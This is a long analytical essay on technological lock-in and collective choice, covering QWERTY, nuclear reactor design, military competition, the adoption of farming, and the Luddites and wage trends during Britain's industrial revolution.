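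In this example the outcome is arbitrary but not a mistake, because half the buyers get their favourite whichever technology wins. It can be a mistake if the two technologies improve at different rates. Suppose every buyer is an R-type, and each adopter adds 0.3 to B's value but only 0.1 to A's. The first buyer chooses A, which is worth 10 to them, over B, which is worth 8, and all the others follow. After a hundred purchases, A is worth 20 to the next buyer. Each buyer chose sensibly, but B would now be worth 38 if all hundred had bought it instead.

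This result was awkward for economists who trusted markets to find the best product. According to IIASA, the research institute in Austria where Arthur wrote the paper, it took him six years and 14 rewrites to get it accepted.

Among other simplifications, the model has no owner for A or B and does not let buyers wait to see what others do. A real manufacturer might sell B at a loss until it gained the lead. Arthur also recognised that two technologies can share a market if their gains from adoption level off, or if users' circumstances differ enough. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, coexisted until the 1920s, partly because the mule could handle a wider range of cotton.

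The model also leaves out the possibility that everyone changes together. On 3 September 1967, all the drivers in Sweden moved from the left side of the road to the right. No driver could safely have switched alone, but Parliament ordered them all to switch at once. About 83 percent of voters had opposed the change in a referendum twelve years earlier, so Sweden was able to correct an established standard, but not because most voters had chosen to.

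If lock-in is what makes a technology hard to steer, we should find people using it who would gladly give it up if others did. Small incentives to switch should fail, but a coordinated switch should succeed and then need little enforcement. After a country moves from driving on the left to driving on the right, for example, few drivers would want to go back on their own.

### The keyboard and the reactor

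The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. The economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys on his machine to stop the type bars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over the machine in 1873 and nearly completed the layout now known as QWERTY. At the start of the 1880s, the United States could not have had many more than 5,000 of these machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters that had no type bars to jam. Some came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

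David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared late in the 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. An office needed a machine that matched its typist's training, and each layout became cheaper to use as more people learned it. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists. David concluded that competition had driven the industry into "standardization on the wrong system".

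His evidence that it was wrong came largely from US Navy experiments in the 1940s, which seemed to show that typists who switched to a layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis searched for the original report and eventually found a copy with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont, as they describe in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996).

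The Navy retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak layout, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists received further training on QWERTY and improved by only 28 percent. But the experimenters measured the two groups differently, using the first and last tests for the Dvorak group and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured improvement by almost half. The Navy's report also did not explain how the Navy chose the typists. According to Earle Strong, a professor, Dvorak himself, who owned the patent, conducted the experiment. Strong tested keyboards for the US government in the 1950s and found no good case for switching.

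This removes most of the evidence that typists are stuck with a much worse keyboard. If Dvorak's layout is only slightly better, or no better, people have little reason to switch, and lock-in isn't needed to explain why they keep QWERTY. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to the needs of their users. That is compatible with part of David's account, since he agreed that Sholes had a real problem to solve, and a layout that suited the machines of 1873 could still have stayed in use after that problem was gone.

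David defended the wider theory of path dependence in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, where he suggested that economists' resistance to it was itself a kind of lock-in. The suggestion is clever, but better typing data would have helped his case more.

Nuclear power is a more consequential example. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water, known as light water, to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this design came to dominate despite a reputation for being inferior, largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily for submarines. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's programme, also directed the building of the civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957 with a reactor developed from a design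 for an aircraft carrier. In those years gas-cooled reactors had seemed more likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

Cowan explains convincingly how light-water reactors got their lead, but it is much harder to show that the other designs were better. They never received the same development, so any comparison depends on guessing how they would have turned out. Arthur urges similar caution about claims that steam cars could have beaten petrol ones. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors, and the advanced models it began building in the 1960s ran years late and far over budget. Canada did better with heavy-water reactors, which it has operated for decades. Evidently, a country could keep its own design if it was willing to pay for it.

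The reactor also differs from Arthur's model in how its lead began. A navy deliberately chose it to power a submarine, for good reasons of its own. Increasing returns then helped the reactor spread to the electricity supply of cities whose residents had no part in that decision.

### Competition between groups

Momentum and lock-in explain why people keep a technology they already have, but Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism better explains why they adopt one they may not want. The theory resembles natural selection and depends on three conditions. Groups must differ in their technologies and in how they organise themselves around them. Some of these arrangements must make a group richer or stronger in war. Those arrangements must then spread, either because strong groups conquer weak ones or because weak groups copy them in time.

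In a hypothetical region of five neighbouring countries, everyone hates the smoke and long shifts of steelworks. Four of the countries ban steelworks, but the fifth does not. Fifty years later, the fifth has annexed two of the others, and the remaining two have repealed their bans. All three surviving countries have steelworks that their people did not want, although each government deliberately chose to allow them. The lack of choice is visible only across the whole region, as Misa's observation about scale would suggest.

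On this theory, people can still decide anything that does not affect their group's strength, such as the colour of the steelworkers' overalls. They also have more freedom where competition is weak, and the usual example is Tokugawa Japan, which neglected firearms during a long peace. Dafoe's wider theory also leaves room for the constructivists, because competition can serve people's wishes or override them, depending on what it rewards. Bicycle makers, for example, competed mainly to please riders, so the designs that survived were ones riders liked.

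Dafoe draws one of his cases from Hughes's history of British electricity. Before 1914, local authorities kept supply divided among many small systems. During the war, munitions factories needed far more power, and the government pressed suppliers to connect their networks. The local preferences that had held up integration for decades counted for much less once the country was fighting for survival. Hughes offered the councils as evidence that technology can be tamed, but the case also suggests that such control may last only until it puts a country at too great a disadvantage against a rival.

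The case is less clear-cut because Britain built most of the connections in peacetime. Parliament set up a body to build a national grid only in 1926, eight years after the war ended. By then politicians were worried about British industry falling behind foreign competitors, a milder form of competition than war, and they had years to debate their response.

Military rivalry should limit people's choices more than competition in a regulated market does. If every textile mill makes children work twelve-hour shifts, an owner who stops alone may go bankrupt, but a parliament can stop all the mills at once so that none is put at a disadvantage. States have no parliament above them that can do the same. A defeated state may also lose the power to make its own decisions, whereas the employees of a bankrupt mill can still vote. International trade falls between the two, because a government can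 regulate its own factories, but the work may then move abroad.

The theory that competition drives countries to adopt technologies can be made to fit any outcome. If a country adopts a weapon, one can say that competition forced it to, and if it does not, that competition must have been weak. To avoid this, a historian has to judge how severe the rivalry was, and how much the technology would add to a group's strength, without looking at what the group eventually did. The theory then predicts that countries with close and dangerous rivals will not hold back from powerful technologies unless they can agree to hold back together and check on each other. A country that gave up a decisive weapon next to an armed enemy and came to no harm would be evidence against the theory.

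Even intense competition does not reliably select what works. The Science History Institute describes the German V-2 rocket as a major setback to the German war economy, and reports that more people died producing it than were killed by its use. Competition takes time to remove mistakes, and during a war leaders act on what they believe will make them strong. They also act on what they believe about their enemies, which is why the United States raced against a German atomic bomb programme that hardly existed.

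### Learning too late

Collingridge's dilemma is that people do not know a technology's harms early on and find it expensive to change later. The American reactor programme fits it well. Manufacturers sold the first large plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Utilities took the low prices as a sign of what reactors would cost, and ordered many more without fixed prices. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) found that the actual costs of building and running the earliest commercial plants became available only after utilities had ordered most of the plants that now exist.

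Momentum and lock-in help explain why late changes cost so much, but they also limit what people know. The engineers who understand a mature system best usually work for the organisations that run it, and *Momentum* observes that the culture of such organisations excludes exploring alternatives. In Arthur's model, people keep learning about technology A by using it, but nobody learns how good its rival B might have become. This is partly why the disputes over keyboards and reactors have lasted so long. It also means that people may discover a technology's harms in time but have no tested replacement.

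Under competition, early knowledge of a technology's dangers may not help at all. Szilard's early warning about a uranium bomb helped get one built. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct would have been little use to a government that believed it might lose the war by waiting.

Countries that industrialise later can study a technology's harms elsewhere while their own systems are still young, an advantage that Collingridge's dilemma seems to rule out. *Momentum*, written with China in mind, makes this argument about cars, among other things, and notes that Western governments mostly regulated large systems only after they had grown. China had a century of other countries' experience with cars to draw on, and in 2009 it became the world's largest car market.

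## The spread of farming

The first farmers could not study the mistakes of earlier farming societies. Between about 11,500 and 5,000 years ago, people began growing crops independently in perhaps a dozen places, including southwest Asia, China, Mexico and New Guinea. Farming now feeds almost everyone. Its spread is the longest-running change that may have happened without anyone deciding on it, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel has used it as an example of such a change in the debate about AI.

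Three claims about the change to farming are easy to confuse: that nobody chose it as a whole, that people chose each step, and that later generations could not go back. Each could be true without the others.

### Growing crops without depending on them

Foragers already knew that seeds grow into plants. At Ohalo II, a camp in what is now Israel, settled hunter-gatherers grew wild cereals about 23,000 years ago and then apparently stopped. Archaeologists have found nothing comparable in the area from the next eight thousand years. *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that people at Jeftelik used sickles for only a small part of their harvest. People at Chogha Golan in Iran may have sown wild barley, according to *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation*.

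Domestication is the genetic change of a plant or animal as people breed it, knowingly or not. Domestic wheat, for example, holds its grain until harvest instead of dropping it as wild wheat does. Experiments suggest that a wild cereal could change this much in fewer than ten human generations, but rice in China may have taken as long as five thousand years. *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering* describes a slow transition like this as a series of small steps that each made people's supply of plant food a little more secure.

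The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), took this slowness as a sign of freedom. They argued that people grew some crops for many centuries while deliberately avoiding dependence on them. In Britain, for example, many people seem to have given up cereals around 3300 BC and gone back to gathering hazelnuts. Archaeologists dispute how widely this happened, since farmers in parts of Scotland seem to have kept growing cereals. Even those who gave up cereals kept their cattle and pigs, so they had not gone back to living by foraging. The slowness gave people time to change their minds, but it also made the change hard to object to, because it took three thousand years and no one lived long enough to see it.

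### How much food an hour's work produced

The usual explanation for farming is that it was a better way to make a living. Bowles (2011) tested this in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive* by estimating how much food people got per hour of work. He could not measure this for prehistoric people, so he used records of five foraging populations and of 15 cereal crops that farmers had grown by hand, without draught animals.

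A fair comparison has to include work outside the field. Suppose a farmer harvests a kilogram of grain for each hour in the field, and each edible kilogram provides 3,500 kilocalories. A fifth of the harvest goes to mice, rot and next year's seed, so the farmer needs 125 hours in the field to have 100 kilograms ready to process. Husking and grinding that grain takes another 100 hours and leaves 75 edible kilograms. The farmer has worked 225 hours for 262,500 kilocalories, or about 1,170 an hour. Ignoring the losses and the processing would give 3,500 an hour.

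Bowles estimated that farming returned an average of 1,041 kilocalories an hour and foraging 1,662, which made farming 63 percent as productive. When he also accounted for the longer wait for a harvest and the risk of relying on two crops instead of many wild species, the figure fell to 58 or 59 percent.

The exact percentage is unreliable because the comparison includes only five foraging populations, and their results varied widely. The direction of the difference is more certain because most of the known biases favour farming. For instance, modern cereals yield far more than the first crops did, and recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want.

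Bowles argues that a family might still plant a little barley because it would compare barley with the least rewarding wild food, not with the average. If hunting brings in 2,000 kilocalories an hour, gathering small seeds 700 and growing barley 1,000, the family gains by replacing the seeds with barley. But it would lose by giving up hunting as well, which makes full-time farming more puzzling.

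### Farming and private property

Customs of sharing food could also discourage foragers from farming. Bowles and Choi (2019), in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property*, describe two men from the Batek, a foraging people in Malaysia, who planted some rice about half a century ago. The others in their group harvested the rice and shared it among everyone, as was the Batek custom with any food that came in large quantities, and the two men gave up farming.

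Suppose a camp has twenty families, and one of them gives up ten baskets of wild food to grow a crop of twenty baskets. If each of the other families takes one basket, the planters keep only one, nine fewer than they gave up. The family gains from planting only if at least ten of its nineteen neighbours leave the crop alone, which it can't ensure by itself.

In Bowles and Choi's model, people either forage or farm, and either share what they produce or claim it as their own. They usually do whatever pays best given what others are doing, so groups that forage and share tend to stay that way, as do groups that farm and recognise private property. But people occasionally act differently, and if enough members of a small group do so at the same time, the whole group can switch. Farming and property support each other because it is easier to say who owns a field or a goat than who owns a passing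 herd of gazelle. With clear ownership, people quarrel less over food and have a reason to invest in land. Farming can therefore take hold in the model even if it produces no more food per hour of work than foraging.

When Bowles and Choi published an earlier version in 2013, the Santa Fe Institute (2013), where Bowles works, explained that farming and private property had developed together and that neither could have survived alone. Gallagher, Shennan and Thomas (2015), in *Transition to farming more likely for small, conservative groups with property rights*, reproduced that model and agreed that property mattered. They also found that farming could emerge without being more productive, although higher productivity helped. By 2019 Bowles and Choi had changed their minds, and they now think that some settled foragers developed private property before farming. At Huaca Prieta on the coast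 of Peru, for instance, families or individuals probably owned fishing nets and stores before anyone there grew beans and avocados.

The model shows that this could have happened, but archaeologists can only infer property rights, including who owned the nets, from indirect evidence. Bowles and Choi also designed their model to explain a rare event, so its prediction that farming would rarely begin is not strong support for it.

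Aboriginal Australians did not take up farming, although they borrowed other technologies from farmers in the region and much of Australia suited crops that people in nearby New Guinea had grown for thousands of years. Bowles and Choi think this was because they lacked suitable property rights. In parts of California, however, people had private property and still did not farm before Europeans arrived. Property may have been necessary for farming, but it evidently did not make farming inevitable. Perhaps some of these people preferred the life they had.

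Bowles and Choi doubt that enough people in a large village would have changed their behaviour at the same time by chance. They suggest that villagers may have discussed and agreed on the new arrangements, which would make the adoption of farming a collective decision, at least locally.

### The population ratchet

Farming populations could grow too large to give up farming. Lenton and Scheffer (2024), in *Spread of the cycles*, describe this as a ratchet. People can take up farming and drop it again while few of them live in a region, but they need the fields once there are more people than the region's wild food can support.

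Farming needs far less land than foraging. In a sample of recent foragers, each family of five used about 60 square kilometres. By one estimate that Bowles and Choi cite, a single hectare of early European wheat could provide more than two-thirds of the calories such a family needed in a year. In a hypothetical valley of 600 square kilometres, foraging would support ten families. Planting one percent of the land with wheat could support about 400. If twelve families lived in the valley, they could return to foraging after two moved away, but if 400 lived there, about 390 would have to leave first.

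At a growth rate of 0.1 percent a year, the valley's population would take about 3,700 years to grow from ten families to 400. Each generation would add about one family for every forty already there. No generation would see a dramatic change or have an obvious moment to stop.

Populations probably grew because settled women could have children closer together, and because children could do useful work on a farm. Crowding does not seem to have started the process, since the population of the Levant had been level or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began there.

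Farmers could also replace foragers just by becoming more numerous, even if they lived no better. Bowles adds that stored grain and livestock are worth stealing, so farmers may have armed themselves more heavily and used those weapons to take land. This is the kind of competition between groups that Dafoe has in mind, and it could spread farming into regions where nobody wanted it.

### Shorter people, more children

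Archaeologists have often found that early farmers were shorter than the foragers before them, although *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* notes exceptions. Poor food and disease in childhood can stunt growth, but height also depends on genes. According to *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*, genetically predicted height fell sharply in Europe when farming arrived. Some of the decline in height therefore came from a change in ancestry rather than worse health.

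Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate genetic from other influences on height. For 167 adults who lived in Europe between about 38,000 and 2,400 years ago, they estimated actual height from the long bones and expected height from DNA, using gene variants that affect height in modern Europeans. The 46 people from the Neolithic, the period when farming took hold, were on average 3.82 centimetres shorter, relative to their expected height, than the 23 people from earlier periods. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time.

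When Marciniak and colleagues added a broader correction for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 centimetres and the probability rose to 12 percent. They think the added correction partly adjusts for the same genes twice. But their genetic scores explained only about 8 percent of the variation in height, so the first method may have corrected for too little. They also mention a larger study that found similar average heights before and after farming arrived in Europe. The first European farmers probably grew up in worse health.

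Later Europeans regained height. Relative to their expected height, they were taller than Neolithic people by 1.95 centimetres in the Copper Age, 2.70 in the Bronze Age and 3.27 in the Iron Age. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and southeast Europe and also found that growth was impaired, then gradually recovered over 6,000 years. But taller people were not necessarily healthy. Among the skeletons that Marciniak and colleagues could check fully, 12 of 13 from the Bronze Age had at least one sign of childhood stress, compared with 14 of 18 from the Neolithic.

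Whether farming benefited people therefore depends on when it is judged. Someone in central Europe 7,000 years ago would probably have called it a mistake. Its benefits now include modern medicine, cities and billions of lives that foraging could not support, though these gains are partly due to later inventions and came too late to help the early farmers.

The answer also depends on what counts as a benefit. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* found that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies, but their populations were growing. It suggests that their bodies may have put less energy into growth and more into having children. A way of life can spread because it produces more children, even if those children are less healthy.

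### Migrants and converts

People's choice about whether to farm depended partly on how farming reached them. Foragers who learned it from neighbours could have refused, but those whose land filled up with farmers had much less choice.

In Europe, farming spread mostly through migration. *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, a 2025 study of ancient DNA, describes farmers moving into Europe from western Anatolia and the Aegean starting about 8,600 years ago, and later having more children with local foragers. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (2025) concludes that farmers mostly had children with other farmers and that foragers learned farming from them only to a limited extent. *Local ancestry inference identifies robust evidence of selection in Neolithic Europe* (2026) estimates that about 80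 percent of the resulting mixed population's ancestry came from the migrants and 20 percent from the foragers.

These percentages don't show how farmers and foragers treated one another. Farmers could have driven foragers out, brought diseases, or simply had more children. The life of one man in Denmark, as described in Ancient Herald's *6,000-year-old Danish hunter-gatherer* (2026), does not fit the harsher possibilities. His ancestry was entirely local, and he died around 3800 BC, about a century after farming reached nearby Zealand. Chemical traces in his teeth show that he switched from seafood to food from the land in his teens, and researchers think farmers probably produced the later food. He may have traded with them, lived among them, or had little alternative.

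China looks different. Researchers analysed the DNA of seven people who lived in and near Beijing between about 11,000 and 7,300 years ago, and concluded that the region's early millet farmers were descended from local people (reported in Chen, 2026, *Chinese scientists trace local origins of early millet farmers in northern China*). Another team studied 149 genomes from Gansu, in northwest China, dating from 4,700 to 3,000 years ago. People there took up wheat, cattle and sheep during this period, all of which had originally come from western Asia, but the team found no western ancestry (reported in 蒲, 2026, *历时12年，科学家破译甘肃先民遗传密码*). People in Gansu had already been growing millet for thousands of years, so they were adding to their farming rather than giving up foraging.

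*The genomic footprints of migration* cautions that ancient DNA can miss migrants who resembled the locals or left no children. Even so, Gansu is good evidence that people could adopt new crops and animals without newcomers replacing them. Europe better supports the theory that larger groups displace smaller ones.

### Who could have stopped

It is hard to see how anyone could have chosen farming as a whole. A village might have agreed to divide up its fields, but nobody could have foreseen the combined effect of thousands of years of such decisions. No government could have imposed farming on a region either, because by Bowles and Choi's dates, the first states appeared about 6,000 years after the first domestic crops in southwest Asia and about 3,900 years after in China.

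The claim that people chose each step is only partly true. It fits a family replacing its poorest wild food with barley, and the people of Gansu. It fits European foragers less well, because farmers settled near many of them uninvited. People born into a crowded farming valley also had little choice about how to live.

Within early farming villages, many households may have had a say. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) compared the sizes of homes within settlements in nine regions, using an inequality scale where 0 means all homes are the same size. Scores were typically between 0.2 and 0.3, with only weak signs of an increase in the 2,000 years after farming became common. House sizes can show that no family had grown much richer than the rest, but not whose opinions counted, or whether women's did. Any say that villagers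 had did not extend to nearby foragers or to the villagers' own descendants.

Whether later generations could return to foraging depended on how many of them there were. Small groups sometimes did, and a few people could leave even a crowded region if there was open country nearby. If the entire population of a crowded region had returned to foraging, most of them would have starved.

But there is little sign that many early farmers tried to go back to foraging and failed, which would be the best evidence that they had lost control. They may not have known that farming was making them less healthy. A difference of three or four centimetres in average height, spread over many generations, would have been almost impossible to notice without written records.

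Rulers later gave people another reason to want to leave farming, but also made leaving harder. In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James Scott argued that early states depended on cereals because tax collectors could easily see, measure and store them. He also argued that many people fled these states and that rulers used force to keep their workers. For people in that position, a lack of wild food was one obstacle to leaving, and a government that depended on their farming was another.

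## Factory machinery in Britain, 1780 to 1850

Whether factory machinery escaped human control depends on whose control is meant. British textile workers, unlike the first farmers, left many records of their complaints. They petitioned Parliament, gave evidence to its committees and wrote letters threatening to burn down mills. They knew that new machines could take away their livelihoods, and they tried to prevent this but failed. The owners, however, directed the machines closely, and the government sent soldiers to protect them.

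### Spinning, weaving and the power loom

Workers made cotton cloth by spinning raw cotton into yarn and then weaving the yarn. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). By about 1795, powered machines in factories had cut this to 300 hours. Women across England who had spun yarn at home lost that income. Weavers still worked at home on handlooms, and merchants needed many more of them to weave the cheap yarn. Britain had about 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820. In the best years, before 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

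Edmund Cartwright spent about £30,000 on a mechanical loom that never made money. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a more successful one in 1803, although it was slow. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Robert Allen (2016) estimates that a good hand weaver sent the shuttle across the cloth 65 times a minute, allowing for stops to mend threads, while Horrocks's loom managed 35. The hand weaver made about 37,000 crossings in a working day of nine and a half hours, while a power loom made only about 27,000 even when a factory ran it for 13 hours. Another new machine gave factories the advantage by coating the yarn with flour paste before weaving, which allowed one worker with an assistant to mind two looms. Together the two looms made about 55,000 crossings a day. The factories also employed women, who earned less than hand weavers.

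Allen calculates that even then the loom barely covered its costs, and only because hand weavers earned so much. If they had earned no more than building labourers, cloth would have been cheaper and a power loom would have needed about 64 crossings a minute to break even, a speed he says looms reached in 1822. Ulster's linen industry supports this. Power looms could weave linen with only small changes, but in the 1840s Ulster's weavers still worked by hand, for about a shilling a day. Manufacturers began buying power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made workers scarcer. The cotton weavers' high wages thus helped make the power loom worth developing, a result that nobody who took up weaving for those wages could have intended.

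Handloom weavers' average earnings fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830. Acemoglu and Johnson mainly blame the power loom, but this is doubtful for the years before 1820, because Britain had only about 14,000 power looms by then. Even at the improved speed of 65 shuttle crossings a minute, they could have done the work of about 20,000 of the 240,000 hand weavers. Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers had crowded into it, and the war with Napoleon had disrupted exports. By 1833 there were at least 100,000 power looms, which makes them a much more convincing explanation for the later fall in earnings.

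By 1820 factory workers earned more than hand weavers, yet most of these weavers stayed at their looms. Some disliked factory discipline. There were also too few factory jobs, with only about 126,000 in the whole cotton industry, most of them in spinning.

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he publicly changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor." Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress, which he had seen as a member of Parliament, probably influenced him.

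### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were textile workers who broke machines, mostly in 1811 and 1812, with smaller outbreaks until 1816. They signed their letters with the name of Ned Ludd, an apprentice who, according to legend, had flattened a stocking frame with a hammer. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) explains that workers in different regions used the name in quite different disputes.

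In Nottinghamshire, knitters made stockings at home on frames that most of them rented. They objected that some hosiers, the merchants who gave them work, were now using wide frames to knit flat cloth, which less skilled, lower-paid workers could cut up and sew into poor stockings. They didn't object to frames in general, or to the wide frames that had long made other goods. The knitters believed the new practice was illegal because a royal charter from Charles II's time seemed to require properly shaped stockings and to permit the destruction of frames that made fraudulent ones. A local newspaper reported that the Luddites broke frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods were bad and would ruin the trade. At first they only disabled the frames, by removing a part.

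The knitters also negotiated. In March 1811 Nottingham hosiers met and recommended paying the old prices for properly made stockings. The agreement broke down because other hosiers ignored it and nobody could make them comply. In 1812 the knitters collected more than 10,000 signatures within days for a law to regulate the trade. The House of Commons weakened their bill and the House of Lords rejected it.

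The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, had more reason to oppose a machine outright, because shearing frames could eliminate their trade. They had campaigned to keep old laws that restricted machinery in the woollen industry, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. Some employers disliked the change too. Small workshops bought shearing frames reluctantly, because they could not match the costs of the big mills. One owner, James Brook, had already taken his frame apart for fear of attack when the Luddites came and smashed it, leaving his hand shears alone.

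In Lancashire and Cheshire, weavers tried to negotiate limits on the power loom before crowds attacked the mills. One crowd burned down a mill near Bolton that held about 170 steam looms. After rioters attacked its mill twice and destroyed Burton's house, the firm Daniel Burton and Sons announced that it would stop using its looms. But the weavers won no general limit on power looms.

The Frame Breaking Act of March 1812 made breaking frames punishable by death. The maximum penalty had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. Perhaps 35,000 troops, including local militia, entered the disturbed districts, according to one estimate that Randall reports. Some mill owners fortified their buildings. In April, William Cartwright and a few soldiers drove off an attack on his mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, fatally wounding two men. Luddites then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall.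 In January 1813 a special court at York sent 17 men to be hanged and others to penal colonies, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*.

### How much did workers gain?

The Luddites' defeat leaves open whether machinery made workers poorer overall. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages, meaning what wages could buy, rose by only 12 percent. Allen named the gap after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

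To measure output per worker, Allen divided estimates of the goods and services Britain produced, adjusted for price changes, by the number of people in work. The output estimates existed only for certain years, such as 1780, 1801 and 1831, so he filled in the years between. For wages, he started from the economic historian Charles Feinstein's figures for manual workers' average earnings and divided them by the cost of living.

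Adjusting for prices can greatly change the result. Suppose a labourer's weekly pay rises from 10 shillings to 12. His real wage grows by 20 percent if prices stay the same, but by only 9 percent if the cost of living rises by 10 percent. Historians have to work out from scattered records what a loaf, a shirt or a rented room cost, and how much of each a family bought.

Gregory Clark, another economic historian, used a different price index and found much faster wage growth, 46.5 percent between 1780 and 1840 in his 2010 estimates. He also thought total output grew more slowly than others believed, which would make workers the main winners of the industrial revolution. Allen objects that Clark improved some of the prices but made others worse, and that even Clark's figures show a pause in wage growth. He also thinks Clark overestimated national income in 1801, and therefore underestimated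 later growth, by relying on rents for newly let property. Because of inflation, new tenants paid more than existing ones.

Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, agrees with Allen on wages but corrects his arithmetic. Crafts had helped produce the output estimates that Allen used. He calculates that output per worker rose 39 percent by Allen's method, not 46, and that wages rose 18 percent in the series Allen used, not 12. Output per worker therefore grew about twice as fast as wages, rather than almost four times as fast.

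Crafts also disputes that workers' share of national income fell. He adjusts wages for the prices of everything Britain produced, rather than the prices of what workers bought. By this measure, wages rose by 34 percent between 1800 and 1840, while output per worker rose by 26 percent. Labour's share therefore rose from 55.8 percent to about 59 percent (55.8 × 1.34 ÷ 1.26). Workers gained less as consumers because the goods that became cheaper, such as cotton cloth, were often exported, so foreign customers benefited from the lower prices. The share of profits also grew, but Crafts finds that this was mainly at the expense of landlords.

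Even a small rise in wages is more impressive given how fast the population was growing. Crafts estimates that if population growth had still affected wages as it did in earlier times, it would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820.

The dispute over wage series is almost entirely about averages, which can rise while a large trade is being ruined. No rise in the average helped the hand weavers, whose numbers had fallen to about 43,000 by 1850. Building labourers in Lancashire had earned about the same as weavers in 1770, but by 1850 they earned three to four times as much as weavers did.

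### Why wages rose later

Allen thinks wages lagged because Britain was short of capital, which includes houses and roads as well as machines. For example, a town might have 100 workers and 100 machines, with each worker minding one machine. If a new method lets each worker mind two, the town has enough labour for 200 machines but still owns only 100. Machines are now scarcer than workers, so the machine owners keep most of the gain. They save some of it and build more machines. When the town has 200, employers have to compete for workers again, and wages rise.

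In Allen's model of the whole economy, workers save nothing and capitalists save about a fifth of their profits. Investment rises from about 6 percent of national output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s, and by mid-century capital has caught up with the new technology. He fitted the model to the shares of national income going to wages, profits and rents in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the pause in wage growth between those dates. When he removed population growth, the pause disappeared, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many new workers.

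Allen's model shows that wages could have stagnated and recovered without any change in workers' power. The model includes no unions or voters, so it cannot show that power was unimportant. Allen also designed it to explain a large fall in labour's share of income, but Crafts's figures show no large fall.

Other historians and economists emphasise bargaining power. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together over wages. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to many working men. Unions gained a right to picket peacefully in 1859 and full legal recognition in 1871, according to Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*.

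Most of these changes came too late to explain why wages began to rise. Crafts finds that real wages grew about 1 percent a year between 1830 and 1860, slightly faster than output per worker. Unions and voters could more plausibly have helped raise wages after 1860, when, by Allen's figures, wages grew 1.6 percent a year and output per worker only 1.0 percent.

The Factory Acts changed working conditions earlier. An 1833 act barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited older children's hours and appointed inspectors to enforce the rules. An 1847 act limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day, which also shortened many men's days because mills could hardly run without the women and teenagers. These laws did little to raise weekly pay directly, but they gave workers more free time and protected children, benefits that wage data do not measure.

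### The argument of *Power and Progress*

Acemoglu and Johnson developed the case for bargaining power in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that "technological change is never enough by itself to raise wages" (quoted in City Journal). In their account, machines that only replace workers can lower wages, while technology that creates new kinds of work tends to raise them. Even then, they argue, workers need countervailing power, such as unions or votes, to secure a share of the gains.

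That claim goes too far. Spinning machines made hand weavers prosperous in the 1790s because their skill was scarce, even though few of them could vote and they had no legal right to bargain together. But they had no means of keeping the gain once the scarcity ended, and the book's argument is much more convincing on this point.

*Live Long and Prosper* (Loungani 2023) reports that the book also says machines did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years. This claim is hard to reconcile with either Feinstein's or Clark's wage figures. Real wages were about 49 percent higher in 1850 than in 1770 on the series that Crafts uses.

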